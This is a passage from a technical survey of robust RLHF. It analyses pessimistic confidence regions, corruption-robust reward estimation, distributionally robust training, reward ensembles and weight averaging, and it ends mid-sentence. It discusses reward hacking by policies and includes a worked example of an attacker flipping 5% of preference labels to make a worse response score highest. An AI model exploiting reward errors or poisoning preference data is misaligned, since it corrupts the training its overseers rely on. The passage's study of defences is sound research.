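The optimal policy also changes, with a response's probability relative to the reference policy now growing linearly with its reward instead of exponentially as under KL. With a reward range of 3.5 and β = 0.5, Huang and colleagues' limits on this relative probability are about 1,100 under KL and 8 with linear growth, ignoring constant factors.

The chi-squared penalty, applied to the ensemble's mean scores at β = 0.5, gives A a probability of 69%, B 17% and C 14%, with a true value of 0.54. The KL penalty at β = 0.5 gave C 64% and a true value of −0.32, but the two coefficients are not on the same scale. For a fairer comparison, the KL coefficient can be raised to about 1.65, which also gives C 14%. A then gets only 57%, and the true value is 0.43. Over all values of β, the best true value is 0.46 with KL and 0.60 with chi-squared, because the steeper chi-squared penalty limits C's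 probability without limiting A's as much.

Huang and colleagues' main algorithm adds this penalty and a KL term to DPO, and trains no separate reward model. They also describe the two-stage version above, which keeps the reward model, so that model could be trained with any of the robust losses. Wang and colleagues' benchmark did not include the two-stage version.

Like the KL penalty, the chi-squared penalty gives little protection against reward model errors on common responses. If reversed labels led the reward model to score A at 0 and B at 1, with C at −1, the chi-squared policy at β = 0.5 would raise B from 45% to 71%, and the true value would fall from 0.45 to 0.29.

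## Carrying a guarantee from corrupted labels to the policy

Pessimistic policy training has a mathematical guarantee that limits how much true reward the policy can lose. The guarantee holds only if the uncertainty set contains the true reward function, and wrong labels can cause the set to exclude it. This is the main theoretical reason to address label errors before relying on pessimism. When the reward is linear, the proof takes only a few lines.

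### A confidence region around the fitted reward

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study a reward of the form θᵀφ(x, y), where φ is a fixed list of d features and θ is a list of weights, as in the Bayesian last layer. Annotators label n pairs according to the Bradley-Terry model with true weights θ*, and minimising the logistic loss gives an estimate θ̂.

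The accuracy of θ̂ depends on how the features differ within the compared pairs. Let Σ be the average of (φ₁ − φ₂)(φ₁ − φ₂)ᵀ over those pairs. With high probability, θ* lies in the region

(θ − θ̂)ᵀΣ(θ − θ̂) ≤ δ², where δ = C√(d + log(1/p)) / (γ√n).

In this formula p is the probability that the region misses θ*, C is an unspecified constant, and γ is the slope of the sigmoid at the largest reward that the limits on φ and θ allow. The region is narrow in directions where the compared responses often differed and wide where they rarely did. If the responses never differed in some direction, Σ has no inverse, so Zhu and colleagues add a small constant to its diagonal and a matching term to δ.

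As with AdvPO, let g be a policy's average features minus a reference vector v, so that its true advantage over the reference is J(π) = θ*ᵀg. The lowest advantage that any weights in the region give the policy is

Ĵ(π) = θ̂ᵀg − w(π), where w(π) = δ√(gᵀΣ⁻¹g).

To check this, write θ = θ̂ + Σ^(−1/2)u. The region then consists of every u with length at most δ. The advantage changes by uᵀΣ^(−1/2)g, which is lowest when u has length δ and points opposite to Σ^(−1/2)g. The worst case is therefore the estimated advantage minus a width of δ‖Σ^(−1/2)g‖.

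Unlike AdvPO's matrix, Σ uses differences within pairs, so the reference vector v matters. Zhu and colleagues give the example of two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first feature never differs, so comparisons provide no information about its weight. As the diagonal constant shrinks, the width for either response alone grows without limit, but the width for the difference between them is at most δ. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v.

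If each response in the three-response example has its own feature and A is the reference, the width is about 1.5δ for B and 3.3δ for C. The width is larger for C because few pairs include it.

### Why the policy loses at most twice the width

Let π̂ be the policy with the highest worst-case advantage Ĵ, and let π* be the best policy under the true reward. If θ* is in the region, then

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) − Ĵ(π̂) ≤ J(π*) − Ĵ(π*) ≤ 2w(π*).

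The first step holds because a policy's worst-case advantage is never above its true advantage. The second holds because π̂ has the highest Ĵ of any policy. The third holds because the estimate θ̂ᵀg is at most w(π*) below the true advantage of π*, and Ĵ subtracts another w(π*).

The result does not include the width of the learned policy. Without pessimism, the bound is w(π*) + w(π̂), and the second term can be very large because training may select a policy for its overestimated reward. For example, if the data compare C with A only once, C has a 12% chance of winning. If it wins, the logistic loss raises C's score above A's as far as the limits on the weights allow, and a policy that maximises the fitted reward chooses C. Subtracting the width removes the incentive to select such a policy. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses and prove that the policy chosen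 by the ordinary fit loses at least 0.1 on average for any n above 1, while the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks as 1/√n. They also prove that no method can improve on the pessimistic rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

The same steps work with any other policy in place of π*. The data therefore need to cover only one good policy, not every policy that training might reach.

### What the preference data must cover

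*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) extends the argument beyond linear rewards. Its algorithm, FREEHAND, fits a reward function from any chosen class, such as neural networks of a given size, and keeps every function in the class whose log-likelihood on the labels is within a fixed margin of the best fit. It then chooses the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over a reference policy across the remaining functions.

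Each candidate reward function has an error in judging how much better the target policy is than the reference, and a root-mean-square error on the reward gaps in the compared pairs. Their coverage coefficient is the largest ratio of the first error to the second across the class of reward functions. A high value means that some reward function could fit the compared pairs well and still badly misjudge the target policy. The loss bound is proportional to this coefficient and to 1/√n.

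If the target is the reference policy, the coefficient is zero, so the learned policy does at least as well as the reference. This also follows directly from the objective, because the reference policy has an advantage of zero under every reward function. The policy that training selects must therefore have a worst-case advantage of at least zero. If the set contains the true reward, the policy's true advantage is also at least zero.

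Coverage of individual tokens is not enough. Zhan and colleagues show that even if a target policy is at most C times as likely as the data to take any single step, it can be C^H times as likely to produce some sequence of H steps. For a response of 200 tokens, a factor of 1.05 at each token can multiply to about 17,000. They prove that with only per-step coverage, some problems leave a loss that no amount of data removes, even when the true reward is a sum of per-step rewards. This difficulty arises because annotators judge whole responses. Restricting the reward class can keep the coverage coefficient much lower than these likelihood ratios, but only if the class still contains the true reward.

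### How a small attack defeats a correct calculation

Both guarantees assume that the labels come from the Bradley-Terry model or a similar one. Even random flips violate this assumption, and in the earlier calculation they left the true A–C gap outside a narrow interval. Targeted errors can reverse the estimated gap.

In the three-response example, 10,000 pairs drawn from the reference policy include about 4,500 comparisons of A with B, 500 of A with C, and 450 of B with C. The rest contain the same response twice. An attacker reverses 5% of all labels by flipping 250 of A's wins over C and 250 of B's wins over C. C now wins 310 of its 500 comparisons with A and 371 of its 450 with B. Fitting rewards with the logistic loss puts C half a point above A, although its true reward is two points lower. The 95% interval for the gap runs from 0.36 to 0.66, so with A as the reference response and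 no KL penalty, the pessimistic policy always chooses C.

The first and last steps of the proof fail here because θ* is outside the region. Suppose the fit's error in a policy's advantage can exceed the width by up to b(π), a bias from the labels. Repeating the argument gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2w(π*) + b(π*) + b(π̂).

The bound again includes the learned policy's own error, which the objective did nothing to limit. As with random flips, more data reduce w but not b. If developers instead widen the region by b, it contains the truth again and the loss is at most 2w(π*) + 2b(π*), which depends only on the best policy. The two kinds of robustness could therefore be combined, with a robust training loss reducing b and a wider region allowing for the bias that remains.

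In the attack on C, no loss function alone could reduce the bias, because the altered labels look almost exactly like honest labels from people who give A, B and C rewards of 1, 0 and 1.5. The attacker changed only 5% of the dataset, but that included more than half of the comparisons involving C. The harm from a given share of wrong labels therefore also depends on coverage.

### Corruption-robust offline RLHF

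Mandal, Nika and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, combine robust reward estimation with pessimistic policy learning and prove bounds for the result. Their attacker inspects the clean dataset and may change up to a fraction η of the examples in any way, including both responses and labels. (They call this fraction ε, but it is not a random flip rate.) They study sequences of H steps with linear rewards and linear state transitions. A language model's complete response can count as a single step.

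The reward estimate comes from a trimmed likelihood, which chooses both the weights and the 1 − η share of the data that those weights explain best. Finding the exact optimum is hard in general, so the algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the 1 − η share of pairs whose labels are most probable under the current weights.
2. Refit the weights to those pairs.

The method stops when the likelihood hardly improves. Since the attacker may also have altered the features, it first robustly estimates their covariance, uses that estimate to rescale them, and filters out outliers.

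Trimming, like R3M's offsets, treats some honest minority votes as mistakes. If the labels for A and C are clean and the true gap is 2, removing the least probable 5% of them raises the fitted gap to about 2.5. The theory's error bounds already allow for this distortion, since they include a bias that grows with η.

If the compared pairs vary enough in every feature direction, the trimmed weights are close to the true ones, and the algorithm trains a policy on them directly, without a confidence region. The theorem requires this variation, called coverage, to be at least five times η in the weakest direction. In the A/B/C data, that coverage is about 0.14, ignoring the direction that raises all three scores equally. The theorem therefore applies only for η up to about 3%, which excludes the 5% attack.

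With weaker coverage, the trimmed weights may be far from the true ones. Mandal and colleagues therefore build a region like FREEHAND's but increase the allowed drop in average log-likelihood by 6ηH√d. A second algorithm searches this region for the reward function that minimizes the best achievable advantage over the reference policy. It then trains a policy on that function with a reinforcement learning method that also tolerates corrupted data.

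The extra slack can make the region too wide to be useful. In the three-response example, d is 3 and H is 1, so the slack is 0.10 at η = 1%. On clean labels, the average log-likelihood of the true rewards is only 0.07 higher than that of a reward function that scores every response at zero. The region therefore includes the zero function, under which no policy has an advantage over the reference, so staying with the reference policy is an optimal choice in the worst case. The factor of 6 is probably loose, and developers would use something smaller. But preference labels are noisy enough that allowing for a few per cent of arbitrary changes can still remove most of the information they provide.

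The appendix proves the same likelihood bound for the ordinary logistic fit, and an intermediate step gives that fit a smaller slack, with a factor of 2 instead of 6. Under weak coverage, then, the wider region restores the guarantee without trimming. The trimmed estimate is essential only under uniform coverage, where the algorithm has no region. The paper combines the two kinds of robustness, but neither of its main results shows that using a robust loss and a pessimistic region together does better than using whichever one suits the data.

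The bounds also grow at different rates with η. The table leaves out all constants and the effects of d and H, so the figures are useful only for comparing growth within a row.

| Condition on the data | Growth of the loss bound | At η = 1% | At η = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs cover every feature direction | Nearly η | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Pairs cover the directions that separate the best policy from the reference | η^(1/4) | 0.32 | 0.47 |
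| The same, plus a condition on the best policy's average features | √η | 0.10 | 0.22 |

Halving the bound requires cutting corruption to a half in the first case, a sixteenth in the second and a quarter in the third. The square root arises because log-likelihood falls with the square of the reward error near the best fit, so a slack proportional to η allows reward errors proportional to √η. The fourth root comes from the algorithm, which has to estimate gradients from a corrupted estimate of policy value. The third case avoids the fourth root because it has direct access to approximate gradients.

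This second source of error may matter less for language models, because developers can draw new responses from the policy and score them. Corrupted preference data then need not affect the policy optimiser except through the reward. If the optimiser were exact, only the √η term would remain in the theorem for the second case.

### How the assumptions compare with language models

Fixed linear features are the least realistic assumption. Developers usually train the whole reward network on the preference labels, as Liu and colleagues describe, so corrupted labels change the features as well as the final weights. If no θ can then reproduce the true reward, a region of weights will not contain it, however wide the region is. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they freeze the features for simplicity. Zhan and colleagues allow neural networks but still assume that the chosen class of reward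 functions contains the true reward.

Even with frozen features, the proven bounds are far too loose to set a penalty. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model has 4,096 features in its final layer, according to Liu and colleagues. Suppose rewards range from −4 to 4, and both the unspecified constant C and √(gᵀΣ⁻¹g) are 1. With 100,000 clean comparisons, the bound on the loss is about 23, although rewards can differ by at most 8. Reducing the bound to 1 would take more than 50 million comparisons. Mandal and colleagues' second case requires a sample size that grows as d⁵/η³, which is about 10²⁴ comparisons for the same features and η = 1%, before constants. The formulas can guide the shape of the penalty, which should grow where comparisons are scarce, but its size has to come from experiments.

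Both trimming and the wider region require η, or at least an upper limit on it. If developers set η too low, the region may exclude the true reward, and if they set it too high, optimisation may leave the policy at the reference. Cleanlab's flags are a poor guide to η because they also mark honest disagreement. Mistakes concentrated on one type of response do more damage than the same number spread evenly, so even an accurate overall rate may be misleading.

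The coverage condition concerns the target policy, so it still holds as the learned policy changes during training. But if annotators rarely saw responses like the best ones, the bound is weak, and only new comparisons can strengthen it.

Approximate optimisation affects the argument less. If training finds a policy whose worst-case advantage is within Δ of the highest possible, the only change to the proof is that its second step adds Δ to the loss. But Δ is hard to know. Zhan and colleagues say that their policy step is computationally hard in general, and propose replacing the strict limit on reward functions with a penalty. Zhu and colleagues suggest penalising departures from the reference policy as a practical substitute for pessimism with neural networks. Neither proposal includes a measurement of Δ.

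The theory has also had little testing. Mandal and colleagues report only preliminary simulations in a grid world and leave language models to future work. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still calls the theoretical understanding of the offline setting relatively limited.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) present a method with a similar structure for language models in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. It combines InfoRM, the reward model that discards irrelevant information, with a penalty on unusual responses. They found that responses exploiting the reward model tend to lie far from the starting model's responses in InfoRM's internal feature space. The penalty uses the Mahalanobis distance √(hᵀS⁻¹h), where h is a response's difference from the average and S is the covariance of the starting model's responses.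 This distance closely resembles the width w(π), and Miao and colleagues argue that their objective is equivalent to pessimistic reinforcement learning in that feature space.

This approach differs from the guarantee above in two ways. First, S measures which responses are common, while Σ measures which differences annotators have judged. If a feature varies widely among ordinary responses but no compared pair differed in it, the Mahalanobis penalty would treat the reward for that feature as well established. Second, InfoRM targets irrelevant features, not wrong labels. It keeps the information that best predicts the annotators' choices, so if the labels consistently favour C, it keeps whatever identifies C.

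## Making the two stages robust one after the other

The simplest way to combine the two methods is to train a more reliable reward model, freeze it, and then train the policy with an objective that accounts for the reward model's remaining errors. Each stage keeps its own code and data, so developers can add the changes to an existing pipeline. How well this works depends largely on what the reward model passes to the policy stage. If it supplies only scores, there is no way to distinguish reliable scores from unreliable ones during policy training.

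### Distributionally robust training at both stages

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* applies DRO to each stage in turn. It measures the distance between two data distributions by total variation, the share of probability that must move to turn one into the other. With a budget ρ of 0.2, the adversary can move up to 20% of the probability.

The reward model minimises the DRO loss given earlier. Finding the worst distribution over the whole dataset at every update would be slow, so the algorithm solves a small version in each minibatch:

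1. Draw n comparisons and compute their losses.
2. Find the weights that give the highest weighted loss, moving at most ρ of the total away from equal weighting.
3. Update the reward model with the weighted gradient.

The implementation uses a general-purpose solver for the weights, but with total variation they have a simple form. The adversary takes ρ of the total weight from the pairs with the lowest losses and gives it all to the pair with the highest loss. In a batch of 10 with ρ = 0.2, the two best-fitted pairs lose all their weight and the worst-fitted pair goes from 10% of the weight to 30%. The table shows the effect in a batch of 64. The last column gives the number of equally weighted pairs that would produce an equally noisy average.

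| ρ | Weight on the worst pair | Effective number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 64 |
| 0.1 | 11.6% | 37 |
| 0.2 | 21.6% | 17 |
| 0.4 | 41.6% | 5.5 |
| 1.0 | 100% | 1 |

As explained earlier, the pair with the highest loss may well be one with a reversed label.

The policy stage uses the same ρ and the same kind of reweighting, but over prompts:

maximise over π the lowest value, over prompt distributions within ρ, of E[r̂(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))].

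At each update, the algorithm draws a batch of prompts, samples a response to each from the current policy, and moves weight to the prompt with the lowest penalised reward. The theoretical version then takes a natural gradient step, which adjusts for how strongly each parameter affects the policy's probabilities. The tested version instead uses PPO and multiplies the rewards or advantages by the prompt weights.

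### Two convergence theorems that do not join up

The theorem for the reward model assumes a linear reward. To bring the worst-case loss within about ε of the best achievable (ε is an error tolerance here, not the flip rate), the algorithm needs about 1/ε² updates on batches of about 1/ε² pairs, ignoring logarithms. Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as many pairs in total. The required batch size also grows with (1 + 2ρ)². The worst case within a small batch differs systematically from the worst case over all the data, and the proof has to account for this bias, which shrinks roughly as √(log n / n) for a batch of n pairs.

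The theorem assumes that the policy's log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, apart from a normalising constant. The number of updates then grows only as log(1/ε), but the batch size grows as 1/ε⁴. The proof also requires every prompt in a batch to keep some minimum weight. The theorem uses total variation distance, under which the adversary gives the best-scoring prompts no weight once ρ exceeds 1/n, so this condition fails except when prompts tie.

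Even if both theorems hold, neither limits how much true reward the policy loses. The reward theorem covers predicting labels on shifted data, and the policy theorem covers optimising whatever reward function the policy optimiser is given. The guarantee in the previous section connected the stages by passing the optimiser a set of plausible reward functions, whereas here it receives a single function and treats it as correct.

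### The policy stage protects against new prompts, not wrong scores

The policy-stage adversary can change only how often each prompt appears. The three-response example has only one prompt, so the adversary has no effect. With the ensemble's mean scores and β = 0.5, the policy still puts 64% of its probability on C.

Adding more prompts does not solve this. The best response distribution for one prompt is the same however often that prompt appears, so a policy that could answer each prompt independently would have the same optimum for every ρ. Real language models share parameters between prompts, so the prompt weights determine which prompts get priority in training, but the same inflated scores still determine which responses the policy favours.

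Rewards are also hard to compare across prompts, because pairwise labels don't determine the overall level of each prompt's scores. If the reward model scored every answer to coding questions three points too low, the adversary would concentrate on those questions however good the answers were. Subtracting the score of a reference response to the same prompt, as AdvPO does, would remove this offset.

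The reward stage offers some protection against response shift, because its adversary reweights whole comparisons, including the responses. But the policy that puts 64% of its probability on C is at a total variation distance of 0.59 from the reference policy, and pairs of its responses are even further from the training pairs. In the paper's tests, the reward model's accuracy dropped sharply once ρ exceeded 0.2.

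### Small gains with a 2-billion-parameter model

The main experiments use a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on 400,000 comparisons from the Unified-Feedback dataset. The table shows selected results. For the reward models, ± marks a standard error over five runs. The last two columns show results for policies trained on only 5,000 examples, with the same ρ as their reward model.

| Training | Reward model: RewardBench | Hard chat subset | Reasoning subset | Policy: MT-Bench | Policy: RewardBench, one run |
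|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.3 ± 0.4 | 45.0 ± 0.4 | 66.8 ± 1.8 | 59.9 ± 0.3 | 48.7 |
| ρ = 0.1 | 72.7 ± 0.1 | 44.3 ± 0.4 | 68.9 ± 0.3 | 61.6 ± 1.0 | 52.3 |
| ρ = 0.2 | 72.9 ± 0.5 | 42.5 ± 0.6 | 71.4 ± 1.6 | 59.5 ± 0.4 | 50.0 |
| ρ = 0.4 | 61.0 ± 4.0 | 33.5 ± 3.7 | 52.1 ± 7.3 | 59.6 ± 0.3 | 49.6 |
| ρ = 1.0 | 46.4 ± 8.7 | 32.3 ± 7.5 | 44.7 ± 10.9 | 59.6 ± 0.2 | 50.2 |

The reward model's best average is 0.6 points above the standard model's, about the size of the error on the difference. Reasoning improved by 4.6 points at ρ = 0.2, about twice its error. The statistically clearest change at that setting is a 2.5-point loss on hard chat questions. At ρ = 0.4, accuracy falls sharply and varies much more between runs, as one would expect if a few pairs dominated each update.

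On MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, the policy gained 1.7 points at ρ = 0.1, but at every other value of ρ it scored slightly below standard PPO. On HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, ρ = 0.1 raised the score from 66.9 ± 0.5 to 68.1 ± 0.3. Both gains are modest and come from the best of six settings.

The larger RewardBench gain, from 48.7 to 52.3, is harder to interpret. In this test, the policy gets credit when it gives the better of two existing responses a higher probability. About 3 of the 3.6 points come from one reasoning subset, where accuracy rose from 14.1% to 38.3%, while the average over the other six reasoning subsets fell from 77.6% to 73.5%. Guessing would score 50%, so something other than correctness seems to determine which response gets the higher probability in the first subset. Length is a possible cause, since longer texts tend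 to have lower total probability.

The policy results also barely change with the quality of the reward model. Between ρ = 0.2 and ρ = 1.0, the reward model's average score drops by more than 26 points, yet the policy's MT-Bench score stays within a point. PPO on 5,000 examples may have changed the policy too little for the reward model to matter. Or the policies may have been trained with unusually good reward models. A detailed breakdown of a single reward model at ρ = 0.4 implies a reasoning score of about 77, far above the five-run average of 52.1. The main results compare two standard stages with two robust ones, so they can't show which stage produced a gain.

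The paper applies the same reweighting to DPO, with clearer gains. The MT-Bench score rose from 61.1 with standard DPO to 64.4 ± 0.9 at ρ = 0.4. The HHH-Alignment score rose from 69.2 to 70.6 at ρ = 0.8, but fell to 64.5 ± 2.6 at ρ = 1.0. Accuracy on the Unified-Feedback test set kept improving, from 60.9 to 64.5. Robust training usually lowers performance somewhat on the original distribution, so part of the benefit may be that extra weight on difficult pairs speeds up learning. The DPO runs used 80 times as much data as the PPO runs, so their better scores don't show that one robust stage works better than two.

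### Mixing the nominal and the worst-case reward

A policy objective can guard against wrong scores only if the reward model also provides some measure of uncertainty. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, train a reward model with five scoring heads on one shared network and use them to define two rewards. The nominal reward is the score from the most confident head, and the worst-case reward is the lowest score from any head. The policy maximises

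λ · (value under the nominal reward) + (1 − λ) · (value under the worst-case reward),

with the usual KL penalty in both terms. Setting λ = 1 gives standard RLHF. The formal objective takes the worst reward function for the policy as a whole, but the experiments use the lowest score for each response, as WCO does.

In the three-response example, suppose the most confident head is one of the three that score C at 4. The lowest score is −2, so λ = 0.4 gives C a reward of 0.4. At β = 0.5, the policy gives C a probability of 2.6% and has a true value of 0.84. With λ = 0.6, C's reward is 1.6, its probability is 23%, and the policy's true value is 0.46, about the same as the reference policy's. With λ = 0.8, the true value is −0.56. The safe range for λ therefore depends on how wrong the nominal head is, which developers usually don't know.

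#### How the heads learn

Yan and colleagues first train an ordinary reward model with the logistic loss. They then use its predicted probability p̂ that one response beats another to set the targets for the five heads. The preferred response gets a target proportional to p̂ − ½, and the rejected response gets the negative of that target. Each comparison goes to one head at random, so each head is trained on about a fifth of the data.

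These targets are bounded, which discourages extreme scores. A reward gap of 3 already produces 90% of the largest possible target. But every head learns from the same first model. If reversed labels cause that model to score C too high, the heads will all tend to make the same mistake, so splitting the data protects less than it appears to.

Each head outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and training adds random noise of size s to the mean. Averaged over the noise, the squared error is

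(μ − target)² + s².

The second term is smallest at s = 0 for every response, however unreliable its label is. Yan and colleagues take the fact that s shrinks steadily during training as evidence that it reflects confidence. It may do so indirectly, if s shrinks more for familiar kinds of text than for unfamiliar ones. But s does not estimate how far the reward could be from the truth, so a confident head can still be wrong. Choosing the most confident head was slightly more accurate than using an ordinary reward model on held-out preferences (75.6% against 74.5%).

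#### Results after 200 and 800 updates

Yan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with PPO and tested it on 16 benchmarks, mostly of knowledge and reasoning. The starting model averaged 62.8% on the 15 benchmarks that report accuracy.

| λ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 (standard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 200 updates | 63.1% | 63.1% | 63.4% | 63.6% | 63.2% | 62.8% |
| After 800 updates | 64.0% | 64.0% | 64.1% | 63.9% | 63.7% | 63.0% |

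After 800 updates, every setting that included the worst case beat standard RLHF. The largest difference was on GSM8K, where standard RLHF lowered accuracy from 33.2% to 31.5% and λ = 0.4 raised it to 36.2%. But using only the worst case (λ = 0) did almost exactly as well on average as the best mixture. The mixture is meant to avoid excessive pessimism, and in these tests it helped only early in training, by at most half a point. The tables have no error bars, so differences of this size may be noise. The benchmarks measure only whether answers are correct, so they can detect damage to the model's abilities but not whether people prefer its responses.

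Yan and colleagues ran two further experiments to explore why low scores might be safer. In one, they trained on either the lowest or the highest head's score. The lowest gave better results on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, the highest on three, and the two tied on one. In the other, they replaced the rewards with random numbers for 200 updates. Training on one random number per response did the most damage, training on the lowest of the heads' random numbers did less, and a constant reward did the least.

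Smaller reward differences could explain the random-reward result more simply than caution does. The lowest of five independent draws from a standard normal distribution has a standard deviation of 0.67, compared with 1 for a single draw. Unless the algorithm rescales rewards, these smaller differences push the policy less, much as raising β by 50% would. Real reward heads may produce a similar effect, because Yan and colleagues found that taking the minimum narrowed the range of rewards. Standard PPO with rescaled rewards or a larger β would have been a useful control.

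### Keeping annotator disagreement for the policy stage

Yan and colleagues also checked how reliable preference labels are. Trained experts and outside annotators agreed on 70% of 209 response pairs and chose opposite winners on only 4.5%. On the rest, one group called a tie and the other chose a winner. A reward model could use this distinction, but their pipeline discards it before policy training.

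Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, proposes giving a reward less weight if an ensemble of value estimates disagrees or if annotators' ratings vary. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking. The experiments used grid worlds and simulated robot control with synthetic annotators, so the results are not evidence about language models. Applying the method to language models would require several ratings of the same response, which most preference datasets lack. It would also require a meaningful zero for the reward, since shrinking a negative score towards zero makes an uncertain response look better.

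### A reward model that supplies its own penalty

InfoRM passes more than a score to the policy stage. It places a noisy bottleneck between the language model and the reward. For each response, an encoder produces the mean and standard deviation of a set of latent features. A random sample from that distribution goes to a small network, which outputs the score. Training minimises

logistic loss + c · KL(latent distribution ‖ standard normal distribution),

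with the KL term summed over both responses in a pair. The constant c sets the price of carrying information through the bottleneck. A feature that carries no information matches the standard normal distribution and costs nothing. A feature with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a KL cost of about 2.3, so it is worth keeping only if it improves the preference predictions enough.

This helped reward models generalise. In tests by Miao and colleagues, InfoRM and standard reward models had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons from the training datasets, though with Llama3-8B InfoRM was 2.4 points more accurate on one dataset. On RewardBench, InfoRM raised accuracy from 64.9% to 68.7% with Llama2-7B and from 77.3% to 78.5% with Qwen2.5-7B. Policies trained with InfoRM also wrote shorter answers.

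During policy training, Miao and colleagues measure the Mahalanobis distance in InfoRM's latent space and subtract γ times that distance from the reward. The penalty therefore depends on features that are relevant to the reward model's scores, whereas the KL penalty responds to any change in word probabilities, including changes that only produce harmless rewording.

#### The equivalence with pessimism

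The claim that this penalty amounts to pessimism depends on how the within-pair covariance Σ in the confidence region relates to the covariance S of the starting model's responses. If the two responses in each pair are independent draws from the starting model and the features average zero, the cross terms vanish and Σ = 2S. With a linear reward, the lowest reward in the region is then the fitted reward minus a multiple of √(hᵀS⁻¹h), which is the penalty.

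But both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so their features are correlated. Suppose that differences between prompts account for 90% of a feature's variance, and differences between answers to the same prompt account for the other 10%. The variance within pairs is then a tenth of what the calculation assumes, so the correct uncertainty is √10, or about 3.2, times as large as the penalty implies. Technical vocabulary could be such a feature, because it varies much more between topics than between two answers to one question. A policy that added jargon to every answer would face too small a penalty.

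#### What each part contributed

Miao and colleagues trained policies with PPO and had GPT-4 compare their responses. The table shows the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost. In each cell, the first number is for prompts that test helpfulness and the second for prompts that test harmlessness.

| Base model | InfoRM against standard reward model | Adding the latent penalty to InfoRM | Latent penalty against KL penalty, both with InfoRM |
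|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 44.6 / 56.0 | 4.0 / 22.9 | 44.0 / 5.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 20.4 / 62.7 | 5.0 / 25.7 | 45.6 / 6.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 66.9 / 59.1 | 12.1 / 21.7 | 34.8 / 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.7 / 63.8 | 3.4 / 15.2 | 34.2 / 4.1 |

Changing the reward model seems to matter more than adding the penalty, but this may be because the first column compares policies trained with no penalty, which left the policy trained on the standard reward model with little to prevent overoptimisation. When Miao and colleagues added a KL penalty to that policy's training, InfoRM's lead on harmlessness fell to 6.5 points with Llama2 and 4.7 with Mistral, and InfoRM lost by 2.2 points with Llama3 and 8.1 with Qwen. On these prompts, an ordinary KL penalty helped about as much as a better reward model.

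On helpfulness prompts, by contrast, InfoRM without a penalty beat the standard reward model with a KL penalty by 47 to 61 points. The KL penalty may have been too strong for these prompts, in which case a smaller coefficient would narrow the latent penalty's lead over the KL penalty. The full method still beat the standard reward model with a KL penalty on both kinds of prompt with all four base models, although by only 6.8 points on harmlessness with Qwen.

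None of the comparisons pairs the latent penalty with a standard reward model. Miao and colleagues argue that this combination would not work, because outliers in a standard model's features do not reliably correspond to responses that exploit the reward. They support this with a plot of the features, not a training run, so the penalty's benefit with a standard reward model remains unknown.

They also use the distance to monitor training. Under normal conditions, about 1% of responses should lie beyond a chosen threshold, and in their runs this share rose sharply as reward hacking appeared. Monitoring the share gives a warning without gold scores, but it can't independently confirm that the latent penalty works, because the penalty directly lowers the same distance. A policy could stay close to the starting model's responses in latent space and still exploit an error that InfoRM has learned.

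### Averaging weights at both stages

An ensemble requires running several reward models on every response. In 2024, Ramé and colleagues introduced weight averaged reward models (WARM), which avoid this by averaging the parameters of several reward models, all trained from the same pretrained network, into one model. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* reports that they found WARM more accurate on unfamiliar data than an ensemble that averages predictions.

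Averaging can weaken what a single run has memorised, including individual reversed labels, but it does not correct errors that every run shares, such as the shrinking of reward gaps by random flips. If the models differ only in a linear scoring layer on top of the same features, averaging the weights gives exactly the mean of their scores. C would then score 2.5, and at β = 0.5 the policy would again put 64% of its probability on C. Deep networks are not linear, so the results can differ, but WARM has no step that lowers uncertain scores. Merging also removes the disagreement between models that a pessimistic objective would need, unless developers keep the original models.

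Miao and colleagues' comparisons are less favourable to WARM. InfoRM led WARM by more than it led an ensemble that averaged predictions, with all four base models and on both kinds of prompt. With Qwen on helpful prompts, it led WARM by 43 points and the ensemble by 13. This suggests that the ensemble would have beaten WARM, but the two were not compared directly, and the result may depend on how each was set up.

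WARP, short for weight averaged rewarded policies, extends the idea to policy training. Several policies start from the same weights and train separately against the reward. Each policy's KL penalty uses a running average of that policy's own weights as its reference, which lets the policy drift further than a fixed reference would. The method then merges the policies' weights and moves the result part of the way back towards the starting model to limit that drift. Merging can remove behaviours that only one run acquired, but if the reward model scores C at 4, every run will learn to produce C and the merged policy will probably do so too.

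Google's 2025 technical report on Gemma 3 lists improved versions of both WARM and WARP among the reinforcement learning methods used to train the models. Weight averaging at both stages has therefore been practical enough for widely used models. Gemma 3's training also included distillation from a larger model and other sources of reward, so its benchmark scores can't show how much either kind of averaging contributed.

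## Training the reward model and the policy against each other

A frozen reward model keeps overrating the same responses however much the policy exploits them. Joint training instead sets up an adversarial game between the two models. As the policy shifts towards a response, training lowers that response's score, and only the preference data counteract this.

### What each term of the game does

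The game is

maximise over π the minimum over r of E_π[r] − E_ref[r] + λ · L(r).

The first two terms are the average rewards of the policy and the reference policy, and L(r) is the average logistic loss of the reward function r on the labelled pairs. The weight λ sets how heavily a reward function is penalised for fitting the labels badly. A confidence region would instead exclude any reward function whose fit is worse than a fixed limit.

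For a single prompt, raising the score of response i by a small amount changes the first two terms by πᵢ − π_ref,ᵢ per point. The adversary therefore lowers the scores of responses that the policy produces more often than the reference policy does, and raises the scores of those it produces less often. The loss term pushes back. The two forces balance when, for every response,

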